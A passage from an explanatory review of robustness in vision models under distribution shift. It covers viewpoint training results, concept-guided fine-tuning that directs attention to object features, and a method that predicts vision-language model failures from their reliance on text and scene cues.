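| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.3% | 1.3 points |

ImageNet-V contains renderings from the viewpoints that another network handled worst, so a large gain there from viewpoint training is unsurprising. The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are small, as expected if the training mostly improved robustness to viewpoint. The small gain on ObjectNet is more surprising, because its photographers deliberately varied viewpoint and rotation, yet the gain was hardly larger than on the renditions in ImageNet-R. ObjectNet's phone pictures also differ from ImageNet in framing and clutter, which viewpoint training does not address.

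Results varied even among tests that mainly change the viewpoint. Scores rose by 8.5 points on MIRO, which shows 120 objects from positions all around a sphere, but by only 1.4 on CO3D and 0.7 on the drone photographs of OOWL500. Neither CO3D nor OOWL500 covers a full sphere, so they may include few of the angles where the training helped most. Learning to handle one range of a factor such as viewpoint can thus have little effect on a test that covers a different range.

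### Concept-guided fine-tuning

Training a network to look at the object has helped with a wider range of changes. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, used only 1,500 ImageNet pictures, three from each of 500 categories. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model lists visible features of each category, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A second program finds these features in the pictures and marks where they are.
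2. Another program traces the classifier's answer back through the network and calculates a relevance Φₚ for each position p, from 0 (no contribution) to 1.
3. Further training raises the relevance of the marked positions and lowers it everywhere else, while encouraging the network to keep its original answers.

If S is the set of marked positions and B is the rest, the part of the loss that controls relevance is

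L = −(0.5 / |S|) Σ_S log Φₚ − (1.2 / |B|) Σ_B log(1 − Φₚ).

The first term is large when the marked features have low relevance, and the second is large when anything else has high relevance. The researchers also tried marking the whole object instead of its individual features. The table gives results for a ViT-B.

| Test | Before | Features marked | Whole object marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
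| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 26.1% | 24.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| SI-Score, position | 33.4% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.8% | 46.3% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| ImageNet sketches | 35.5% | 36.3% | 36.0% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and SI-Score, but by much less on renditions and sketches. Elisha and colleagues explain that these images often lack complicated backgrounds, so the network has less misleading context to ignore. Marking whole objects instead of their parts worked almost as well on the shifted tests, which suggests that directing the network towards the object mattered more than identifying its parts.

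Better general accuracy could explain part of the gain on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, because the pictures in ImageNet-A were chosen from those ResNet-50 got wrong. The ViT-B gained one point on ImageNet and 10 on ImageNet-A, which is close to that trend. But DINOv2 gained 10 points on ImageNet-A and only half a point on ImageNet.

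The method also worked about equally well for categories left out of the extra training. Averaged over four networks, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 6.1 points for the categories included in that training and 6.5 points for the others, so the networks had learned more than the appearance of particular objects.

Ignoring the background may not have caused all these gains. Removing the second term of the loss lowered the ViT-B's score by 5 points on ImageNet-A and about 4 on rotated objects, but by less than 1 on ObjectNet. Removing the first term hardly changed its ObjectNet score either. A version trained without either term would show how much the additional training achieves by itself. The paper reports the tuned ViT-B's ObjectNet score as 42.3% in one comparison and 54.3% in another, so the changes within each comparison are more reliable than the absolute scores.

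### Shift-Reliance Alignment

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tried to predict which vision-language model would fail under a particular shift. The models answered questions such as "is there a fork?", and two main cues could mislead them: text in the picture, and a scene in which the object would normally appear. The predicted error is

predicted error = E₀ + Σⱼ Rⱼdⱼ

where E₀ is the model's error on a set of source questions, Rⱼ is its reliance on cue j, and dⱼ is the share of questions in the new setting on which that cue misleads.

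To measure how much a model relies on the scene, a program erases an object from a photograph and leaves the things that usually appear with it. The model is asked whether the edited picture contains the erased object and, as a control, whether it contains an unrelated object that is also absent. Reliance is the difference between the two error rates, so errors caused by the editing largely cancel out.

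Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 30 points, while model B has a source error of 10% and a reliance of 5 points. If the cue misleads on 10% of questions, the predicted error is 8% for A and 10.5% for B. If the cue misleads on half of the questions, the predicted error is 20% for A and 12.5% for B, so B is better. The predicted errors are equal when the cue misleads on 20% of questions.

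How much models relied on words or scenes in edited pictures predicted their failures on real ones. Across nine models not used to design the method, those that relied more on words pasted into a picture also tended to be misled more by handwritten stickers in photographs (rank correlation 0.93). Across 18 models, those that relied more on scenes tended to report absent objects more often in unedited photographs (rank correlation 0.78).

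Across the 18 models, reliance on text did not predict reliance on scenes. The rank correlation was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. The sample is too small to show a trade-off, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely. A single-factor test can predict failures in very different pictures if the same cue misleads the model in both. Without a shared cue or weakness, even a large effect in one test is a poor predictor of the effect in another. The small gains on ImageNet-R from viewpoint training also suggest this.

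Mohammad and Younis used their predictions to choose among 21 models, and registered the choices before testing on new pictures. In two photograph collections where most questions were misleading, the chosen models got 18.8% of questions wrong, compared with 30.4% for the models with the lowest source error. The choices brought no clear gain on COCO, where even the misleading questions caused few errors. A simpler rule, always using the model that least often reported absent objects on a standard test, did equally well on the first two collections but worse across a wider range of tests.

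The method needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the program that estimates how often a cue misleads. It also assumes that the effects of different cues add up. This assumption may fail when several things change at once, as it did for the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT.
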